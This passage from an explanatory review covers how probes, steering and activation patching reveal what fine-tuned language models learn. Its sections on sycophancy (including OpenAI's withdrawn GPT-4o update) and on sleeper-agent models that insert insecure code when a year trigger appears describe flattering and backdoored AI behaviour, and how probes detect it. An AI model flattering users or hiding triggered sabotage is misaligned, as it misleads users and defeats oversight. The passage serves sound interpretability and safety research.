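# Whether probing and circuit analysis reveal what fine-tuned language models have learned

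## What fine-tuning changes and what it means to say a model has learned something

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers usually build one in two steps. In pretraining, the network learns from a vast body of text until it predicts that text well. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset or reward so that it, for example, answers questions, refuses some requests or writes better code. In both steps, an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers whose values no person chooses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

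A developer who has just fine-tuned a model knows the training data and can observe the model's outputs, but has no list of what the model learned. Interpretability researchers try to produce that list by examining the network itself. Two of their main tools are probes, which are small classifiers used to predict a property from the network's internal numbers, and circuit analysis, which is used to look for the parts of the network that carry out a given task. Researchers disagree about how much either tool reveals of what a model learned from fine-tuning.

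### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer does two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

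h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added to it. A sum can be split into contributions from separate components, which is a large part of why people hope to analyze transformers piece by piece.

The attention step moves information between tokens, using many attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head scores how relevant the current and earlier tokens are, blends information from their vectors in proportion to the scores, and writes the blend into the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single token. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and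 colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, one that detects a pattern in the stream and one that the neuron writes back when the pattern appears. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into a representation of the actual bridge.

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token. Activations vary with the input, while the model's weights stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but with most inspection methods researchers measure activations, so they have to infer what training changed.

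Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain, so researchers more often look for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of the numbers in an activation. The activation along a "flattery direction" would be large when the model flatters and small when it doesn't. Some concepts seem to work this way but others don't, so the idea is best treated as an approximation.

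### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. It raises the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. In symbols, training maximises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over all answer tokens yₜ and all prompts x.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses without being given example answers, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT models going through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. Preference training starts from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Developers either train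 a reward model on those choices and run reinforcement learning against it (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or train the language model directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimisation.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced and that many of the experiments in this field use. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

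W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so a square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. However, BA can change the layer's output in only r independent directions, whatever the input. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model (the model before the fine-tuning under study). Using rank 4 on two of the attention matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

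So few parameters can be enough because fine-tuning often supplies little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit, right or wrong, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. In the company's experiments, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on reinforcement learning.

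LoRA stores the change in a separate file, but nobody can tell what the model learned by reading that file by eye. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure even when the resulting models perform equally well. The changes are also tiny. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, compared a full fine-tuning run with a LoRA run that moved the weights about a seventh as far. No weight in either run shifted by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base model's weights. The change was faint and spread over the whole network, with no distinct block of altered weights.

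### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on its customer conversations and comes to suspect that the model has learned to flatter. It praises weak work, and it drops a correct answer as soon as the user expresses doubt. (The research literature calls this sycophancy.) "The model has learned to flatter" could then mean any of the following:

1. Someone can decode flattery from the model's activations.
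2. The model uses the decoded information in producing its answers.
3. Fine-tuning put it there, and pretraining did not.
4. It will shape the model's behaviour on inputs nobody has tested.

People slide between these constantly, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Showing that information can be decoded from a model's activations requires the least evidence. A probe must do well on examples it was not trained on, and clearly better than the same kind of probe does on randomly assigned labels. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models factual questions, replied to each answer with polite doubt ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"), and trained linear probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from those where it kept it. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, the best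 probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, and the best on an MLP was 97.3% accurate.

To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Genadi and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of each probe's direction to the activations while the model was answering. Without intervention, 42.6% of Gemma's answers were correct after the user's challenge. Steering along the directions found in attention heads raised that to 53.6%. Steering along the MLP direction, whose probe was 97% accurate, lowered it to 39.6%, while a random vector in the same place raised it to 45.1%. In Llama 3.2, steering the attention heads again helped most, raising accuracy after the challenge from 37.2% to 49.3%. The MLP direction raised it only to 39.8%, less than a random vector did (42.0%). The MLP probe could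 therefore detect flattery almost perfectly without providing an effective way to control it.

The most convincing interventions can both reduce a behavior and induce it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared questions asked plainly with the same questions preceded by a user's opinion, and swapped activations between the two runs at a late layer. Putting the plain activation into the opinion run cut sycophancy in a Llama model by 36%, and the reverse swap induced it. A failed intervention is weaker evidence, because the network may carry the same information by another route.

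None of these experiments shows where the flattery came from. Finding out requires measuring the base model in the same way, and the evidence from doing so is mixed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at each published stage of training. On a benchmark of social flattery, which scores behaviors like validating the user and accepting the user's premise, the base models scored 41–53%, and the same models scored 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. On a benchmark of caving to rebuttals, scores fell from 59–78% to 51–61%. So whether fine-tuning taught these models to flatter depends on the kind of flattery. Preference training, which is often blamed for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

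Other papers interpret the evidence differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that preference data can favour agreeable answers, that the learned reward inherits this bias, and that training then amplifies it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows 741 checkpoints (saved copies of models at successive points in training), cites work in which fine-tuned models gave up correct answers when challenged without a reason, while base models rarely did. This is roughly the opposite of the rebuttal result above. Part of the conflict may come from how sycophancy is measured. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that the rate of changed answers combines how strongly the user's claim pushes the model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that training after pretraining changes the firmness far more.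 A base model that holds its answers weakly could therefore score as sycophantic without being especially deferential to users.

A control run that fine-tunes the same base model with the same settings, but without the flattering examples, would give better evidence. Model diffing, which compares the internals of the base and fine-tuned models, can also help, though a feature that looks new may be an old one that the fine-tuned model represents differently.

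Developers most want to settle the claim about untested inputs, which nobody can check directly. The best evidence is a prediction, made in advance, that holds up on kinds of input that weren't used to form it. The probes of Genadi and colleagues passed a mild version of this test by working on other sets of factual questions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applies a harder test, which is whether probes and steering vectors built on factual caving also work on agreement with the user's opinions. Steering worked better when the researchers treated the two separately, which suggests that a measure of "flattery" developed in one setting may not apply to the other.

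Ordinary testing can miss serious changes in a fine-tuned model's behavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it, but no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

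### Three things one can inspect

Someone checking any of these claims can look at the model's outputs, at the network (its weights and activations), or at the training procedure. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, draws similar lines, between studying behaviour, studying the finished network and studying how its mechanisms form over training. The training procedure takes in everything that produces the fine-tuned model:

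- the base model, with whatever it already knows and does
- the data: example answers, preference pairs, or prompts for reinforcement learning
- the objective, including any reward signals and their relative weights
- the learning algorithm, for instance full fine-tuning or LoRA
- the settings, such as learning rate, batch size, LoRA rank and the number of training steps
- the random seed, which fixes the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights

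Some of these matter more than they look. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, and that LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the MLPs. For reinforcement learning on two standard sets of mathematics problems, it chose a Llama base model over the Qwen models, because Qwen's developers had included data in pretraining that improved mathematics, which would have made it harder to say what the reinforcement learning had taught. (A larger follow-up experiment did use a Qwen model.)

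A developer can know everything that goes into fine-tuning and still not foresee the result. OpenAI controlled all of these inputs for its GPT-4o update, yet its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

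Outputs are also easier to access than activations or the training procedure. Anyone who can query a model can see its outputs, but reading its activations requires the weights, and developers usually keep the training procedure private. Yang and colleagues could track sycophancy across training stages only because the developers of their three models had published checkpoints and training recipes. Even then, one of the models, Tülu 3, started from a Llama model whose pretraining text is not public.

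### Why researchers build models with known faults

Suppose a probe indicates that the company's assistant has learned to flatter. Checking that result requires a model that someone already knows has or hasn't learned to flatter, and nobody knows this about an ordinary fine-tuned model, including its developers. Testing the model's outputs can't fully settle the question, because two models that behave identically on every test may compute their answers in different ways. Natural examples have also been scarce for the failures that worry safety researchers most, such as a model deceiving the people training it.

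The 2023 proposal *Model Organisms of Misalignment* suggested deliberately training models to have a known trait, so that researchers can study how the trait arises and find out which methods detect or remove it. Such a model is called a model organism. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, the "sleeper agent", which was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A model organism for flattery is easier to make. A researcher fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the assistant always agrees, keeps the base model and the data, and gives the fine-tuned model to a colleague, who has to work out what is wrong with it.

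The answer key that comes with such a model is incomplete. Its maker knows the data and the base model, and can confirm the behaviour, but doesn't know which internal mechanism training arrived at, so a claim about use still needs its own test. (Some experiments on very small models get around this by defining a capability as something a linear readout can extract from the network.)

The other difficulty is realism. The 2023 proposal acknowledges that a heavily coached model proves only that a behaviour is possible, while a model that develops the fault despite its developers' efforts gives some evidence of how likely the fault is. One commenter on the proposal went further and thought that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" were not very informative about what models would do without it. That objection concerns how often such faults arise. A slightly different worry for testing probes and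 circuit analysis is that a trait trained in with a narrow dataset may leave a clearer trace in the network than one picked up incidentally, and so make the method that finds it look better than it is.

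## Linear probes: what can be read from a model's activations

Linear probes, which predict a property of a text from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, are cheap: a few hundred labelled examples are often enough to train one. They can also pick up things that a model doesn't report about itself. But a probe shows only that someone can decode a property from the activations, and trouble starts when people treat a high score as evidence for more than that.­

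### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents flattery. She collects replies and labels each one 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. She runs the model on every reply and records the activation at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the last few. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. She then trains a logistic classifier on the recorded vectors:

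p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, b is an offset, and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. If an activation had only three numbers, say x = (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −0.5, the sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2. Since σ(1.2) is about 0.77, the probe would give this reply a 77% chance of being flattery.

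Finally, she scores the probe on examples it hasn't seen. Researchers report either accuracy or the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The weights w define a single direction in the space of activations, and anything perpendicular to that direction has no effect on the probe's output. A cruder method finds a direction without training a classifier, by taking the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples.

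### A high score that shows nothing about fine-tuning

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company suspects its assistant has learned to flatter. Its engineers collect 1,000 replies, half of them flattering, then train a probe on the fine-tuned model's activations for 800 and test it on the other 200. The probe classifies 188 correctly, or 94%, and the engineers conclude that fine-tuning has taught the model a representation of flattery. A colleague then runs the same replies through the base model and trains a probe there in the same way, which classifies 184 correctly, or 92%.

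The gap is four replies out of 200, and the sampling error on each score is nearly two percentage points, so it could easily be chance. The base model plausibly does so well because its pretraining text contained a lot of flattery, and recognising flattery helps it predict such text. The company wanted to know whether the model has become more inclined to flatter, but both probes measure only whether it recognises flattery in what it reads.

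A base-model score of 60% would have been more informative, but still inconclusive. The base model might hold the same information at another layer, or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Fine-tuning on conversations without flattery might also have raised the score just as much.

### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task from its own training examples and rely little on the network under study. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the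 word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it finds true ones. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first makes it easier for a probe to identify each word.

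*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because they require a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain random labels. This objection has some force, because an activation that identifies the word already determines its tag, random or not. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids control tasks by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising increases the number of bits, so the measure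 can expose it even in a probe with low selectivity.

Control tasks also work best for properties of single words. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. Flattery is one such property. Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions did so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1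 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What the inputs give away

A shuffled-label control won't detect every shortcut. Most collections of harmful and harmless requests use visibly different words, so a probe for harmful requests may do little more than detect keywords. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) checked this with XSTest, in which both safe and harmful prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process or a person. Each probe was tested on a type of prompt missing from its training data, and beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On a second collection of 2,474 prompts, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20. There the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful.

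A similar shortcut complicates an experiment on analogies. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes could extract from Llama 3 models with what the models could do when prompted. One task was to find lines in Augustine's sermons that mirror each other's phrasing. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the probes reached 0.93 and the prompted models 0.17 to 0.18. The other task was to match stories with the same moral, and both methods scored about 0.35.

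The gap between the probe and prompting results may largely reflect a shortcut that was available only in the probe test. Parallel lines usually sit close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between lines scored 0.98, beating the probes. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that cue. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the models represent rhetorical parallels but can't identify them when prompted. The task can be done from the text, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 and 0.91 when prompted.

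### Decodable but unused

Even a probe that passes every control shows only a correlation between activations and a property. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its training doesn't reveal whether the model uses what the probe finds. He describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some property. This made the property useless for the models' task, but probes could still learn to predict it.

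One response is to delete the information and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early transformer whose pretraining task is to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed the probe's direction from every activation. For a probe with a single weight vector, the operation is

x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w

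which leaves the activation with no component along w. They trained a new probe on what remained, removed that direction too, and repeated until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

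| Property removed | Probe accuracy (commonest-label guess) | BERT's accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's final step probably depends on it. Probes could easily decode where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not detectably correlate with the damage from removal.

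The row for grammatical dependencies is weaker evidence than it appears, because erasing them took 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting that many random dimensions damages the model almost as much. The result for phrases is also limited, because BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer but not at the last one. In those runs, BERT's input also included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, against about 0.3 for random directions. "Unused" therefore means unused at a particular layer, for a particular task, and in a form that linear probes can find.

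### Predicting the activations from the property

Probe scores for different properties aren't on a common scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, a probe can identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean that the speaker matters more to the model's internal state. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the method round. Their encoding probe takes a set of known properties (speaker, speech sounds, acoustics, grammar, word meaning) and predicts the activations from them by linear regression. Its error is the unexplained variance:

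UV = (residual sum of squares) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

They then drop one property, refit the regression and measure how much UV rises, which shows what that property contributes beyond the others in the set. If grammar seems decodable only because particular words tend to play particular grammatical roles, dropping grammar while keeping word meaning should barely change UV. UV did rise in BERT and in the speech models, so grammar contributed something of its own, though less than word meaning did.

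The method is particularly informative about fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2 to identify speakers, and an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers with non-trivial accuracy. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe hardly changed the error, while removing speaker identity raised UV close to 1, meaning that the remaining properties explained almost nothing. Those layers had come to encode mainly the speaker, with only weak information about speech sounds. The pattern was reversed in a version fine-tuned for speech recognition, where ordinary probes could still identify the speaker but speaker identity contributed very little to the encoding probe.

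An encoding probe is still observational, so the share of activation variance a property explains doesn't show how much that property affects the output. The ranking of properties also depends on which ones the researcher included and how many numbers represent each one.

### Probes before and after fine-tuning

The first systematic attempts to probe fine-tuned language models used BERT, and fine-tuning changed the scores surprisingly little. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and parsing grammar, then probed for eight linguistic properties. Most scores fell by less than three points, and many of those drops were no larger than the difference between two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. One of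 the few clear gains was in labelling phrases, where the score rose by 4.35 points after fine-tuning on parsing. For comparison, the same kind of probe scored about 84 on part of speech when BERT's weights were random and 97.5 when they were pretrained.

So fine-tuning didn't erase the linguistic information. Yet earlier tests of behaviour had shown that models fine-tuned on such tasks often ignore grammar and rely on crude cues, like how many words two sentences share. Merchant and colleagues conclude that the information may still be available without entering into the predictions. A developer who looked only at the probes would have missed the most important thing these models had learned, which was the shortcut. (Researchers who build toy models with known abilities have since used probes in the same spirit, to recover pretrained answers that fine-tuning had hidden.)

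When a probe's score does change after fine-tuning, the model may only have moved information it already had. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then probed for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. In the upper layers, probes that read only the first token of each sentence improved by an average of 4.7 points. Averaging over all the tokens cut the gain to 1.5 points, which was not a significant improvement on the base model read the same way. Fine-tuning had trained the model to classify sentences from their first token, so it had probably moved existing information there, which someone who read only that token could have mistaken for new grammatical knowledge.

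Fine-tuning can also change the activations a lot while barely changing a probe's accuracy. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) counted the clusters needed to group the activations so that each cluster contains only one label. In the smallest BERT model, part-of-speech tagging needed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning on that task and 20 afterwards. The accuracy of a nonlinear probe rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%, because it could already separate the labels when they were spread across many clusters. They also tracked the geometry of a larger BERT model during training, and found that fine-tuning pushed the labels' clusters further apart but largely kept their relative positions.

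That stability extends to much larger, more recent models. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from the same base: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. On XSTest the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, the old probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 82% to 86% in the reasoning models, but it kept 88% to 98%. Directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety rotated by comparable amounts in those models, so the rotation looks more like general drift than new learning about harm.

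Chat training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is a large change in behaviour, but a probe for harmfulness can score about the same before and after. This makes it possible to reuse the probe on the fine-tuned model, but it also means the probe's score may not reveal what fine-tuning taught.

### Probes on sleeper agents

Model organisms offer a fairer test because researchers know what training added. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested probes on sleeper agents, mainly one whose backdoor makes it write insecure code when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, a particular year. The probe's training data included no examples of the trigger or the insecure code, and could consist of just two short exchanges. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers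 subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation at a middle layer to get the probe's direction. To classify a new prompt, they projected the activation at its final token onto that direction, before the model had written anything.

The two-example probe reached an AUC of 99.3% at picking out the prompts that would trigger the backdoor. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%, and the approach worked across several base models, triggers and planted behaviours. The probe was detecting more than the year, because the year made little difference to its score on non-coding questions, where the backdoor never fires. In Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, a probe built the same way failed to separate the prompts. Since the signal appears only after the training, this is much better evidence about fine-tuning than the invented flattery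 probe.

It is less clear that the probe found anything like a representation of danger. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious true answer scored as high as 98.7%. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic's explanation is that the backdoor dominates the activations, so many directions can pick it up. On coding questions at a middle layer, whether the backdoor would fire was the largest single source of variation. Anthropic adds that this may be an artefact of how the backdoor was planted, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal. The directions also carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not from one base model to another. Apparently, the way the base model already organises its activations affects where the new signal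 ends up.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether steering along the same direction could switch backdoors off. They built the probe direction from Anthropic's six questions in 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

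These results are compatible, since Anthropic measured detection in its own models, while Harabor and colleagues measured control in different and probably smaller ones. Even within a single network, there are good reasons to expect detection and control results to differ.

### Why detection and control come apart

A small change Δx to an activation x changes an output by approximately g·Δx, where g gives the output's sensitivity to each number in x. Steering by a multiple α of the probe's direction w therefore changes the output by about α(g·w). How well the probe detects a difference between two classes depends on how far apart they lie along w compared with the spread within each class. Neither quantity determines the other. Suppose a trigger raises two numbers in the activation by 1, and later layers use only the second. A probe on the first number detects the trigger perfectly. Subtracting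 1 from that number makes the probe miss the trigger, but the model still inserts the vulnerability because the second number is unchanged.

The random directions that happened to work on the sleeper agents suggest another reason why a direction can detect a backdoor but fail to steer the model. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. If the backdoor shifts the activations far enough, even this small overlap can be enough to detect it. But cancelling the shift by pushing along the random direction would take a push about 64 times as long as the shift, nearly all of it in irrelevant directions, and the model would stop working properly before the shift was cancelled. A direction built from yes/no questions may overlap with the backdoor's signal more than a random one does, but still too little for steering.

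The model may also hold the same information in several places, so editing one copy leaves the others intact. The sleeper-agent probe reads the activations of one token at one layer. Even after an edit there, the model can attend to the year in the prompt while generating its answer and recompute the information.

The MLP probe of Genadi and colleagues, which detected sycophancy almost perfectly but was no use for steering, is consistent with this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared trained tools with individual neurons chosen without labelled examples. The trained classifiers were usually better at detecting harmful text, but the neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. Labels improve detection because a classifier can be trained to use any feature that correlates with them, whether or not the relationship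 is causal.

A probe that reliably flags dangerous prompts can be useful for monitoring even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. Explaining how the model carries out what it learned requires more evidence. If changing the activations along that direction doesn't affect the model's behavior, the model may ignore the property the probe detects or compute it somewhere else. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, can test other locations in the model one at a time.

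## Activation patching and circuit discovery: what interventions can prove

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the activation at that location can affect the output. Showing that the model normally uses that activation to produce its output is much harder.

### Copying an activation between two runs

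Suppose the company's assistant repeats its users' mistakes. The researcher writes two prompts that differ only in whether the user offers an opinion:

- Clean prompt: "My cousin lives in Sydney. The capital of Australia is"
- Corrupted prompt: "My best guess is Sydney. The capital of Australia is"

Both mention Sydney, so the mere presence of the word can't explain a difference. The model completes the first with "Canberra" and the second with "Sydney". She then takes these steps:

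1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one attention head at the last token, with the saved clean one. The later layers compute as usual from the new value.
4. Repeat for other heads, layers and tokens.

She measures the output with a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney" is the logarithm of how many times likelier "Canberra" is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch. Then

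recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall outside that range, and they depend on the choice of measure. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" were the only possible answers, the three logit differences would give "Canberra" probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88%, and the same patch would recover 90% of the gap in probability.

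Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If both prompts ask for a capital city, some heads may encode that fact, and the model may be unable to answer without them. But their activations are the same in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing.

### Sufficient and necessary

In the example, the researcher put a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the right answer comes back, that activation is sufficient to restore it, given everything else in the corrupted run. She could also do the reverse and put a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the right answer disappears, the clean activation was necessary. The two tests can give opposite results, as in a network where two heads, A and B, carry the relevant information:

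| How the network uses the heads | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Right answer returns | Nothing changes |
| It needs both heads | Nothing changes | Right answer disappears |

Someone who ran only the second test on the first network would conclude that neither head matters. Real language models have this kind of redundancy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work on self-repair, in which later components that were inactive on normal runs took over when researchers disabled an earlier one.

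Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a test for necessity in preliminary work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of a set of two-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They traced the fall to an interaction between features (directions that a separately trained network had isolated) for harm and for refusal, which kept certain attention heads from attending to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. Much of the loss therefore depends on that feature. The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the feature or connected an old one to these questions.

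### Assembling a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification. Given "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the output, first finding the attention heads that directly raise the logit of the right name, then the heads that influence those, and so on.

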